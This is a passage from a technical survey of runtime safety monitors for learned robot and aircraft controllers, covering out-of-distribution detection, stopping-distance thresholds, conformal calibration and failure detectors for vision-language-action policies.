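Operational design domain (ODD) monitors check whether the system is still within the conditions it was designed for. Dario and colleagues compare the aircraft's position and attitude with six permitted ranges. For example, the distance along the approach must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, and the roll angle no more than 10 degrees either way. An aircraft 2 nautical miles out with 12 degrees of roll fails the check, even if its image is clear. Their ODD also requires clear daylight, but the monitor could not check this because the dataset had no weather or lighting records.

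Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors are designed to detect inputs unlike the training data. The monitor in the runway example measures four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, the number of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are). It learns the usual range of each property from the training images and rejects any image with an extreme value. For example, if nearly all training images have a brightness between 0.30 and 0.70, it rejects a new image with a brightness of 0.78.

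Checking properties separately can miss an unusual combination. A distance score avoids this by measuring how far an input is from the training data as a whole. One common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the way properties vary together. For two properties, it is

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations by which the input differs from the training averages, and ρ is the correlation between the properties.

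Suppose brighter warehouse images usually show more edges, with a correlation of 0.8. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average on both properties has a squared Mahalanobis distance of d² = 0.9/0.36 = 2.5, or a distance of about 1.6. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average in brightness but 1.5 below average in edges has d² = 8.1/0.36 = 22.5, or a distance of about 4.7. Neither property is extreme in either image, but a bright image with few edges is rare in the training data. It might come from a camera with condensation on its lens.

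Out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors check a model's internal values or outputs for signs that it is making an error on the current input. For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues record internal values from correct detections and draw boxes around clusters of them. If a box spans 1.2 to 3.0 on one value and −0.5 to 0.8 on another, a new detection with values of 2.1 and 1.4 is outside it. The monitor raises an alarm if a detection is outside every box.

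Many researchers use the term OOD detector for methods that read a model's internal values. Dario and colleagues assign these methods to the OMS class instead, because an odd internal value may come from an unusual input or from the model misinterpreting an ordinary one. The Mahalanobis distance can belong to either class, depending on whether engineers apply it to properties of the image or to values inside the model. ODD and OOD monitors can reject an image before the model processes it, but an OMS monitor needs the values the model produces during processing. On the runway images, each class detected some errors that the others missed.

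### Does unfamiliar mean unsafe?

OOD monitors are useful for safety only to the extent that models fail on unfamiliar inputs and succeed on familiar ones. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested whether unfamiliar inputs lead to failure, using a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained a small neural network to control the cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. To count as safe, the cart had to keep the pole within 12 degrees of vertical and stay near the centre of its track for 20 steps. Under many of the new settings, the cart moved very differently than in training but stayed well within the safety limits. The network handled changes in mass but did worse under stronger gravity and at some pole lengths.

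Models can also make errors on familiar inputs. Ferreira and colleagues point out that even the best image classifier in their survey got about 9% of test images wrong, although those images came from the same source as its training data. An OOD monitor is not designed to reject such images. Unfamiliarity is still a reasonable warning sign when nothing better is available, because tests provide little evidence of how a policy will behave on inputs unlike those tested.

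Lin and colleagues propose predicting violations of the safety rule directly. In one of their experiments, a simulated model car drives along a hallway and must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls. A neural network predicts the car's next five states from its last five. The monitor calculates a safety margin by subtracting 0.3 metres from the smallest predicted distance to a wall. If that distance is 0.5 metres, the margin is 0.2 metres.

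The prediction may be wrong, so the monitor also tracks how much its recent predictions overstated the margin. It sets an allowance for these errors and raises an alarm if the predicted margin is smaller, such as 0.2 metres when the allowance is 0.25 metres. The allowance grows when the predictions become less reliable. The method also collects cases with large errors and trains additional predictors on them.

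The table gives detection coverage and then precision, the share of alarms that were correct. The unfamiliar conditions were missing or noisy readings from the car's 21 lidar beams.

| Conditions | Prediction alone | With error allowance | With allowance and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 40% / 93% | 90% / 56% | Not applicable |
| Five lidar beams missing | 48% / 100% | 56% / 92% | 94% / 76% |
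| Heavy lidar noise | 79% / 97% | 96% / 61% | 98% / 79% |

The full method detected nearly all violations in both unfamiliar conditions, usually almost five steps ahead, but it also raised more false alarms. However, Lin and colleagues assumed that the monitor had the exact positions of the car and the walls, and the lidar faults affected only the car's controller. On the warehouse robot, a failing scanner could give wrong data to the policy and the monitor at the same time. The results do not show how well the method would work in that case.

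### Worked case: a taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet is a neural network for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. According to *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), the network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. Steering changes the next image, so an error in one estimate can affect all later estimates and steering.

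*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes monitors designed for a system of this type in a flight simulator. When success meant staying within 40 feet of the centre line, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier images were darker than those in the training data, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow was clearly visible on the ground. A simple ODD monitor could check the time of day, but it would not detect a dark sky at noon.

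They then considered dirt or an insect on the camera lens. A monitor that raised an alarm for any spot above a certain size would give many false alarms, because the network tolerates dirt in much of the image. In simulation, He and colleagues placed a black square in different parts of the image and mapped where it made the system fail. The risky areas were near the horizon and near the front wheel. The monitor uses this map in four steps:

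1. A conventional algorithm finds the blocked parts of the image.
2. The monitor gives each blocked part a weight from the risk map and adds the weights together.
3. If the total exceeds a threshold, the monitor checks that the obstruction persists and that darkness is not the cause.
4. If the problem is real, a switch replaces the network with a fallback, such as estimating the position from previous movement, or stopping and calling a remote operator.

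Suppose each blocked part of the image has a weight of 0 in the sky and 0.9 near the wheel, and the threshold is 1. A smear across ten parts of the sky scores 0, while an insect covering two parts near the wheel scores 1.8 and triggers the alarm. The monitor reads only the camera image, but its risk map depends on how the network was trained, so engineers would have to make a new map after retraining. He and colleagues give no miss rate for this monitor.

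Other researchers have used TaxiNet to test general detectors of unfamiliar images. In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022), daylight faded during a simulated evening until the system failed at 6:20 p.m. The detector raised an alert 68 minutes before the failure, while one of the two methods used for comparison raised its alert 65 minutes after it. When the camera was knocked askew, the detector took an average of 19 to 25 time steps to respond. An hour's warning of nightfall is ample, but 20 steps may be too many if images from a crooked camera are already causing the system to steer the aircraft off the runway.

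*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) used a detector to make a simulated aircraft brake to a stop when its signal indicated trouble. The signal came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, usually less accurately if the image is unlike those in training. Over 80% of the runs interrupted by braking would otherwise have ended in failure, so unfamiliar images were a good indicator of danger for the image corruptions tested. This figure covers only runs in which the aircraft braked, so it cannot be used to determine how many failures the detector missed.

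*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) trained a classifier to detect images that would lead TaxiNet to steer an aircraft off the runway. For twelve combinations of runway, time of day and cloud cover, the paper calculated the starting positions from which the aircraft would eventually leave the runway, and labelled the images from those positions as dangerous. The trained classifier classified some views as dangerous by day but safe at night, when the lights along the centre line help TaxiNet to locate the aircraft.

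A later paper, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), compared these labels with simpler ones based on the size of TaxiNet's error. The simpler labels marked some images as failures even though the aircraft would have stayed on the runway, and elsewhere they were too optimistic.

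## Setting the threshold

A monitor's threshold sets the balance between missed detections and false alarms. If the signal is a physical quantity such as distance, engineers can calculate the threshold from the robot's speed, braking ability and delays. No formula links a learned detector's score, such as 0.7, to danger, so engineers have to set that threshold from recorded cases.

### Stopping distance

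A moving robot needs enough clear space to react and brake, plus a gap at the end. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, calculates this as

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a) + m

where v is the speed, t is the delay before braking starts, a is the braking deceleration and m is a safety margin. The example is a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres:

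- distance travelled during the delay: 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.30 m
- distance travelled while braking: 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.45 m
- margin: 0.20 m

The total is 0.95 metres. If a pallet blocks part of the view and the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear space, the monitor should stop or change the command, whatever the policy's confidence. Slowing down may be enough, since the total at 1 metre per second is 0.76 metres, which is within the clear space. The braking term grows with the square of the speed, so at 2.4 metres per second the total would be 2.6 metres.

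The inputs should reflect bad conditions rather than typical ones. *Zephyron* uses the robot's lowest deceleration in tests and counts the age of the oldest image the system will accept as part of the delay.

### Sensor error and old readings

If a scanner's distances can be wrong by 5 centimetres, an obstacle may be 5 centimetres closer than measured. The monitor should therefore subtract 5 centimetres from each reading or, equivalently, add 5 centimetres to the threshold. More generally, the monitor should consider every state of the world consistent with the readings and permit an action only if it is safe in all of them.

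*Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor of this type on a simulated arm with five joints and a forbidden region. The joint readings contained errors of limited size from rounding, jitter and calibration, and the monitor tracked the set of joint positions that could have produced them. Each new reading makes this set harder to describe, so the monitor regularly replaces it with a simpler set that contains the original. The monitor cannot miss a violation as long as the real errors stay within the assumed limits, and it missed none in about 700,000 events in the experiment.

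An oversized set can cause false alarms because it may overlap the forbidden region while the arm is safely outside it. With the best single simplification method, the monitor gave false alarms on 29.7% of safe events. Choosing among four methods at each step kept the sets smaller and cut the rate to about 1.8%. A monitor can therefore allow for sensor error and still be usable, if the allowance is close to the real error.

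Old readings need a further allowance because things move after the sensor measures them. *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (2026), a study of robot groups that take turns broadcasting, bounds the resulting position error by the relative speed multiplied by the reading's age. If a robot and a person approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, a scan that is 0.1 seconds old can overstate the distance between them by 26 centimetres.

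Some tasks tolerate such errors. In *Alpha*, a block-grasping robot tolerated data that was half a second old. The experiment was meant to test delays of up to 1.5 seconds, but the simulation stored only half a second of past observations, so every attempt had the same half-second delay. The result is therefore not evidence that older data would be harmless. If a block moved steadily at 5 centimetres per second, the error would exceed the gripper's 3.5-centimetre tolerance after 0.7 seconds.

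Plans also go out of date. *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (2026) describes a robot that keeps moving while a language model works out what to do next. The robot draws a disc around each pedestrian's predicted position, and makes the disc larger for predictions further ahead. A separate clock triggers the brakes at a deadline, whether or not the language model has answered.

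The table adds illustrative allowances to Or's example one at a time. The last row also drops the assumption that the obstacle stands still.

| Added assumption | Distance at which braking must begin |
|---|---|
| None (the original example) | 0.95 m |
| The scan may be another 0.1 s old | 1.07 m |
| The measured distance may be 5 cm too long | 1.12 m |
| The brakes achieve only 1.2 m/s² | 1.27 m |
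| A person walks towards the robot at 1.4 m/s until it stops | 3.16 m |

A robot that brakes whenever anyone is within 3.16 metres would get little done in a shared aisle. At 0.5 metres per second, the braking distance threshold falls to 1.60 metres under the same assumptions, which supports Negri's rule of slowing the robot in steps as people get closer.

A monitor can also avoid planning for the worst case every time by estimating the probability of a violation and applying a threshold to that estimate. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) use simulated runs to learn a model of how a system moves between states. The model gives each transition a range of probabilities, and the monitor uses the highest risk consistent with those ranges. Suppose the estimated chance that the robot will come too close to a worker in the next second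 is 5–25%. With a threshold of 20%, the monitor raises an alarm because the top of the range exceeds the threshold, even though the middle is only 15%. More data would narrow the range and remove some needless alarms, but someone would still have to choose the threshold.

### Conformal calibration

A learned detector's score may rank cases by danger without being a true probability. Conformal calibration sets a threshold using only this ranking. Suppose a higher score means more danger. To limit misses, developers would:

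1. Collect N unsafe cases that they did not use to train the detector.
2. Compute the score of each case and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the kth lowest score, so that the monitor raises an alarm on any new case with that score or higher.

Suppose a new unsafe case arises under the same conditions as the N calibration cases. If there are no ties, the new case is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 cases. The monitor misses it only if its score is below the threshold, which means that its score is one of the k lowest. The probability of a miss is therefore k/(N + 1).

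With 39 unsafe cases and the threshold at the second-lowest score, the bound on the chance of missing a new unsafe case is 2/40, or 5%. This bound does not depend on how accurate the detector is or how its scores are distributed.

Since k must be at least 1, the lowest miss rate that N unsafe cases can guarantee is 1/(N + 1). That is 5% with 19 cases, 1% with 99 and 0.1% with 999. Guaranteeing a lower rate from the ranking alone requires raising an alarm on some or all cases regardless of their scores. Unsafe cases are usually scarce. If 4% of trips are hazardous, as in the earlier shared-aisle example, collecting 99 unsafe cases takes about 2,500 trips, and 999 takes about 25,000.

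Engineers can use the same method to choose a margin for a physical formula. If they compare 99 scanner readings with the true distances and the largest overestimate is 6 centimetres, a 6-centimetre margin will cover the next reading's error with 99% probability. *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* uses simulated data in this way to set two margins, including one for the robot's deviations from its planned path. Because the chances of failure add up, if each margin fails at most 5% of the time, engineers can count on both holding only 90% of the time.

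### Which error does the guarantee limit?

Successful runs are much easier to collect than failures, so many developers calibrate on successes alone. Suppose they take the highest score from each of 19 successful runs and set the threshold at the largest of these. A new successful run has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it, so the false alarm rate is at most 5%.

This calibration does not limit misses, because it uses no information about how failures score. If the detector gave every failure a low score, the monitor would miss them all and still meet its 5% limit on false alarms. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates a detector for a two-armed robot on successful runs, so its guarantee covers only false alarms.

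In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), conformal thresholds based on successful runs produced very few false alarms but detected a fairly low share of failures. A simpler threshold that varied during the run detected many more failures but produced more false alarms. A "95% guarantee" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cases the developers used to set the threshold.

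To limit misses, the calibration cases must contain what the monitor is supposed to detect. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) requires every calibration recording to include at least one moment when the event of interest occurs.

### Testing thresholds calibrated on unsafe cases

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used unsafe cases to calibrate a driver-warning system. Software predicted how nearby road users would move, and the system warned the driver if one was likely to come too close. The data came from recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, and the calibration sets contained only 50 to 70 unsafe cases. Over 100 random divisions of the data into calibration and test sets, the average miss rate was within one or two percentage points of the target. The false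 alarm rate was well below 1%.

In the second, harder experiment, a neural network estimated the probability that a gripper would pick up a synthetic object, and the monitor had to warn of failed grasps. With a target miss rate of 5%, the monitor missed 5% of failed grasps and gave false alarms on 11% of successful ones. Raising the target to 10% increased misses to 10% and reduced false alarms to 4%.

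Luo and colleagues then replaced the network's estimates with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false alarm rate rose to 90–95%. A random score cannot separate failures from successes, so the monitor can catch 95% of failures only by raising an alarm on about 95% of all grasps. A guaranteed miss rate therefore does not show that a detector is useful, and developers also need to measure its false alarm rate.

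Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, used even fewer failures. They simulated a quadcopter whose controller did not know about the obstacles in a room, and 52% of its flights ended in a collision. For each of 25 unsafe flights, they recorded the position, angles and velocity at the moment of failure. The monitor measures how far the quadcopter's current state is from the nearest recorded unsafe state and from the nearest safe one, and raises an alarm if the unsafe state is close enough relative to the safe one.

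Unlike most conformal methods, this one doesn't need separate cases for training and calibration, because it sets the threshold from the distances among all 25 unsafe states. With 25 states, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%. At a target miss rate of 20%, none of 50 test flights with the warning system ended in a collision. In a larger test, with 20 new sets of 25 unsafe flights and 500 test flights for each, the share of flights that crashed without a warning stayed within the predicted limit. That limit is the target miss rate multiplied by the crash rate, so a 10% target and a 52% crash rate give a limit of 5.2% of all flights.

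The method also worked with camera images. In a simulation of a quadcopter flying through a gate, a person watched videos of 200 flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. Feldman and colleagues tried four ways of condensing the images into fewer numbers, using 30 of these unsafe flights at a time. The average miss rate stayed below the target with all four, though some gave more false alarms than others.

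The guarantee covers whole flights even though the calibration uses one moment from each. If the monitor raises no alarm during an unsafe flight, it also raises none at the moment the flight becomes unsafe, so the miss rate for flights cannot be higher than the miss rate for those moments. But an alarm at that moment counts as a detection even if it is too late to prevent the crash. Feldman and colleagues suggest marking a state from several time steps earlier. For the warehouse robot, the marked state should come before the last point at which braking can prevent a collision.

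### Limiting both errors with Learn-then-Test

The conformal limit applies to the average miss rate over the calibration sets that developers might have collected, so the miss rate from any one set may exceed it. Suppose they set the threshold at the lowest score of 19 unsafe cases, which gives an average miss rate of 5%. The true miss rate will exceed 10% if all 19 scores are above the lowest tenth of unsafe scores. For independent cases, the probability of this is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%, so about one team in seven would get more than twice the intended miss rate despite following the procedure correctly.

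*Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a method for limiting the error rate of the chosen threshold itself, with a stated level of confidence. The method can limit misses and false alarms together. Developers list candidate thresholds and start by assuming that each one's error rate is too high. They keep a candidate only if the calibration data provide strong enough evidence against that assumption.

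The evidence is a p-value, the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if the true error rate were exactly at the limit. Each candidate has one p-value for misses and another for false alarms, and the test uses the larger one. Suppose developers have 60 failed runs and 60 successful ones, and want 95% confidence that both error rates are at most 10%. Since they are testing three candidates, they divide the permitted 5% chance of a mistake by three, so a candidate passes only if its larger p-value is at most 0.017.

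| Threshold | Misses in 60 failures | False alarms in 60 successes | Larger p-value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 9 | 0.93 | Discard |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.014 | Keep |
| 0.8 | 7 | 0 | 0.75 | Discard |

If the threshold of 0.6 had led to two misses, its p-value would have been 0.053 and no candidate would have passed. The observed miss rate would have been only 3.3%, but 60 failures are too few to rule out a true rate above 10% with the required confidence. When no candidate passes, the method returns no threshold, and the developers learn before deployment that they need more data, a better detector or looser limits. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a VLA failure detector and got no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 experimental runs, depending on the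 limits requested.

The formula for the p-value can decide the outcome. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) sets out the method with a general formula,

p = exp(−2n(α − r)²)

where n is the number of cases, α is the limit and r is the observed error rate, which must be below the limit. For one miss in 60 and a limit of 10%, this gives 0.43, so the threshold of 0.6 would fail. The table uses the exact binomial probability instead, as Podolinsky and colleagues do. It applies only when each case is either an error or not, but it needs far fewer cases to reach the same conclusion.

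### What the guarantees assume

Both methods assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Conformal calibration needs exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Otherwise the new case may be more likely to rank low than high, which makes the calculated miss rate invalid.

Successive video frames do not meet this condition. A thousand frames from one near-collision are nearly identical and provide little more information than a single case. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* therefore uses only the highest score from each run. It also warns that worn hardware, sensor drift, new surroundings and changes in operator behavior can make old calibration data unrepresentative.

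Feldman and colleagues tested how the miss rate changes with the mix of failures. They set a target of 5% misses and varied how often the quadcopter started in each half of the room, which changed the obstacles it was likely to hit. When the calibration flights came from both halves, even in a ratio of one to three, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mix of test flights. When the calibration flights all came from one half, the miss rate rose sharply as more test flights started in the other. Calibration data therefore do not need to match the exact frequency of each type of failure, but leaving a type out can push the miss rate well above the target. If one failure in ten is of a new type that the monitor always misses, and it misses 5% of the rest, the overall miss rate is 14.5%.

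Some mismatch between calibration data and deployment is almost unavoidable when robots take on new tasks, because data from those tasks do not exist when developers set the threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which monitors VLAs, calibrates on successful runs of familiar tasks and acknowledges that its false alarm guarantee holds only approximately on unfamiliar ones.

An average can also hide poor performance in particular conditions. Suppose a tenth of the warehouse's hazardous cases occur in dim light. If the monitor misses 2% of hazards in good light and 32% in dim light, its overall miss rate is still 5%. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this problem by adapting the calibration to the scene. Its monitor uses a vision-language model to assess whether a car's planned path is safe. In simulated edge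 cases, the method improved the calibration of two such models, using the same settings for both.

Misses may also cluster. Luo and colleagues note that a low average miss rate may reassure a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but is less reassuring to the operator of a large fleet. One unfamiliar condition could make many vehicles' monitors fail at once. They found little sign of clustering in their driving data and describe the variation between test sets as very low. But at a target miss rate of 6%, the variance they report implies a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points, so the miss rate on a single test set could be well above the target.

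*JEPA-Shield* (2026) uses conformal calibration to put a safety margin around a robot's predicted path, and points out that the guarantee does not automatically apply to the path a planner selects from many candidates. If the margin is too small for 5% of paths, it will be too small for about five of 100 candidates. A planner that prefers paths with the most apparent clearance may favour those whose clearance the model has overestimated.

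### The cost of checking repeatedly

At 10 checks a second, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per check produces an average of 36 false alarms an hour. The robot swarm has the same problem. *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* puts the chance that noise in one distance measurement exceeds the safety margin on the order of 1 in 100,000. A swarm of 100 robots makes about 100,000 measurements a second, so such errors occur roughly once a second.

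A monitor that checks 10 times a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift, so to average one false alarm per shift it would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 288,000 checks. Guaranteeing that rate by calibrating on individual checks would take at least 287,999 safe cases, and neighbouring checks would not count as separate cases.

Calibrating on the highest score in each run is more practical, because the guarantee then covers the whole run. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) evaluates detectors on this basis, counting a successful run as a false alarm if the detector gives a warning at any point. Even a low rate per run can cause many needless stops. With 40 robots each making 200 trips a day, a 5% false alarm rate per trip would mean 400 needless stops a day.

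Engineers can also require several alarms in a row before the robot responds. With a 0.1% false alarm rate per check, the chance of false alarms on any given run of three checks would be one in a billion if errors were independent, but real errors often persist. For example, a reflection from a glass door can mislead a scanner for as long as the robot faces it. Repeated checks also help less with detecting hazards when errors persist, because a scanner that misses the door once will probably miss it again.

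Waiting for confirmation also takes time. At 10 checks a second, two extra checks add 0.2 seconds to the delay. In Or's example, the robot travels another 0.24 metres in that time, so the stopping distance rises from 0.95 to 1.19 metres.

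## Detectors that read the policy and its actions

Monitors that check only sensors and inputs cannot predict how well a policy will handle those inputs. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA on simulated tasks after changing the camera, lighting, layout, instruction or another feature. The policy still succeeded in 751 of 1,400 rollouts, so an alarm on every unfamiliar input would have been false more than half the time. Other detectors therefore examine the policy's internal values, its planned actions or its progress on the task. Nearly all of them predict whether the task will fail rather than whether someone will get hurt.

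### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small model that developers train to extract information from a VLA's internal activations. *SAFE* (2025) found that activations from failing rollouts tend to gather in one region, even across different tasks. In one rollout, the activations stayed outside that region until the robot dropped a pot.

SAFE's detector reads the activations from the VLA's last layer, just before the model turns them into actions. One version gives each step a value between 0 and 1 and sums them. If a normal step scores 0.1 and a failing one 0.9, the total after 50 steps is 5 when every step is normal and 21 when the failure starts at step 31. Because the total also grows in successful rollouts, the threshold has to rise with time. SAFE sets it by conformal calibration on successful rollouts, which limits false alarms but not misses. The other version uses an LSTM,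 a small network that carries a memory from step to step, and its score stays between 0 and 1.

On simulated tasks left out of the detector's training, the two versions had average AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77 across four combinations of policy and benchmark. For OpenVLA alone, they reached 0.73 and 0.72, while scores based on the model's action probabilities reached only 0.50 to 0.54, about as good as guessing. The activations therefore contain information about failure that these probabilities do not.

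SAFE needs only one label per rollout, success or failure, but it applies that label to every step. If the warehouse robot carries a tote correctly for 20 seconds and then drops it, all 20 seconds count as examples of failure. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) argues that this makes alarms come too early or too late, and labels individual moments instead. To reduce the labeling work, it first trains the detector on a rough signal based on how much consecutive action plans disagree and how large the planned movements are. People then label only the rollouts about which the detector is least certain. Because the rough signal is a weighted sum, it cannot treat both very small movements (a stuck robot) and very large ones (an erratic robot) as suspicious, so the human labels have to correct it for one or the other.

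*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* trains its detector without labelling individual moments. Training pushes the highest score in a failed rollout above the highest score in a successful one, and scores after the sharpest rise above those before it. On unseen tasks with OpenVLA, its balanced accuracy was 0.83, compared with 0.78 for SAFE's summing version. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

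A probe can also be trained without examples of failure. *Progress Probes P²* trains a linear probe on demonstrations to estimate how much of the task the robot has completed, and compares the estimate with the progress expected at that point. If the estimate is still 40% after 30 seconds on a 20-second task, the robot is probably failing.

### Disagreement between successive plans

If a policy plans 50 actions and executes 20 before planning again, the 30 unused actions cover the same period as the first 30 of the new plan. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) introduced STAC, a detector that compares these overlapping parts of consecutive plans. It is based on the hypothesis, stated in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, that large differences between them correlate with later failure.

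STAC samples a batch of plans each time and compares it with the previous batch. Comparing single plans could mislead, because there may be two good ways round a pallet and the policy may pick between them at random. If five of ten plans went left before and five of ten go left now, the batches match, but if all ten now turn back towards the shelf, the statistical distance between the batches is large. STAC adds up these distances over the rollout and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold calibrated on successful rollouts.

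STAC needs no access to the policy's activations, but the sampling is slow. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports 67 milliseconds for one π0.5 query and 224 milliseconds with STAC. STAC also cannot detect a policy that is consistently wrong. If a robot steadily carries the tote to the wrong cart, its plans agree with each other.

Agia and colleagues therefore paired STAC with a model that assesses progress from video. Together they detected over 97% of failures in the experiments, 18% more than either detector alone. Those experiments used diffusion policies, which generate actions by refining random noise, on a few mobile manipulation tasks. STAC's results vary much more on VLAs. In *SAFE*'s tests on unseen tasks, STAC's AUROC was 0.85 for π0-FAST, slightly better than SAFE's, but 0.48 for the closely related π0.

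### Combining activations and plans

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines a check on activations with a consistency check that needs less computation. The consistency check compares one old plan with one new plan and divides the difference by the extent of the planned movement. A difference of 2 centimetres scores 0.5 if the gripper is moving 4 centimetres, but 0.05 if it is moving 40. The detector then smooths the score heavily, because a policy may change its plan once for a good reason.

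The other check measures the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's last-layer activations and those from its fine-tuning data. VLAs that start from random noise can have different activations for the same image, so this check uses the same noise every time. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold. It needs the fine-tuning data and access to the activations, but no recorded failures. It adds only 1–2% to query time.

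The consistency check worked well when the robot made fast, jerky movements, and the activation check was often better when the robot kept retrying the same action. Combining them did not always help. With π0.5 on a real-world task that required handling blocks precisely, the consistency check scored 0.95 on a combined measure of precision and detection, the activation check scored 0.73 and the pair scored 0.81. The argument for using both is that developers seldom know in advance which failures a new task will produce.

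### A second model that watches the video

A vision-language model can judge an attempt without access to the policy. Agia and colleagues gave one the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asked whether the robot was failing. The time limit matters because a slow robot and a stuck one can look the same. GPT-4o, the model they used in 2024, took an average of 14 seconds to answer, so they used it only for failures that were not urgent.

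Newer models are faster but still make many mistakes. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 video judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. The judges did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact. In video, a peg that stops just short of its hole looks much like one that is in. When the video was ambiguous, the judges tended to answer "success", the more dangerous bias for a monitor. More reasoning didn't remove the bias, but cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome improved the best judge by about two percentage points.

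These judges saw finished attempts, but a runtime monitor has to judge an attempt still in progress. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* tested that case with a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.84 for the paper's own probe. Part of the gap may arise because the test counted a whole attempt as failed if any single frame was judged as failing, which gives a video judge many chances to raise a false alarm. The video model was also much slower. It took 2.3 seconds per step, long enough for the warehouse robot to travel 3.5 metres, while the probe took a thousandth of a second.

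### Predicting what an action will do

The detectors above judge a proposed action by its consistency, or by the state of the policy or the scene. Liu and colleagues' system, ReAP, also estimates what the action will lead to. They first train a detector to turn camera images into a compact description and a risk score. In a failed rollout, the target score rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so nobody has to mark when the failure began. A second network uses the current description and the proposed actions to predict the description afterwards. The detector then scores this prediction, and ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk score is too high.

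If the gripper is a few centimetres to the left of a tote's handle, the image looks normal, but closing the gripper would knock the tote off the shelf. A detector that uses only the image has little evidence of the problem until the tote moves, while ReAP can in principle respond before the gripper closes.

In simulation with OpenVLA, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.77, and its first alarm came on average 33% of the way through a failed rollout, counting a miss as 100%. The figures for SAFE's summing version were 0.69 and 64%. To check that the predictor used the actions, Liu and colleagues replaced each proposed plan with one from another attempt at the same task, and the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67. On a real robot picking up cubes, ReAP scored 0.80 and SAFE 0.68, but the two scored nearly the same on cloth folding and plate stacking. The image detector takes about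 10 milliseconds, and the predictor adds 14 milliseconds to each policy query.

### Access and shared blind spots

| Detector | What it reads | Access it needs | Failures it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Last-layer activations | The policy's internal values; recorded successes and failures | Those whose activations resemble success |
| STAC | Many sampled plans per query | Repeated queries; plans that overlap | Steady, confident mistakes |
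| VLA-FAIL | Last-layer activations and one plan per query | Internal values; fine-tuning data; plans that overlap | Mistakes with consistent plans and familiar activations |
| Video judge | Video and the instruction | None | Those that depend on contact or happen quickly |
| ReAP | Camera images and proposed actions | Proposed actions; recorded successes and failures | Those the cameras do not show, or that are unlike the recorded ones |

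A detector that relies only on the policy's camera images can't detect what those images leave out. If someone's foot is outside every camera's view, it doesn't affect the policy's activations or plans, and ReAP starts its predictions from the same incomplete images. A video judge has the same problem unless it has its own camera. Faulty images may be just as hard to detect, since in Suh and colleagues' tests a frozen wrist image barely changed the robot's movements at first.

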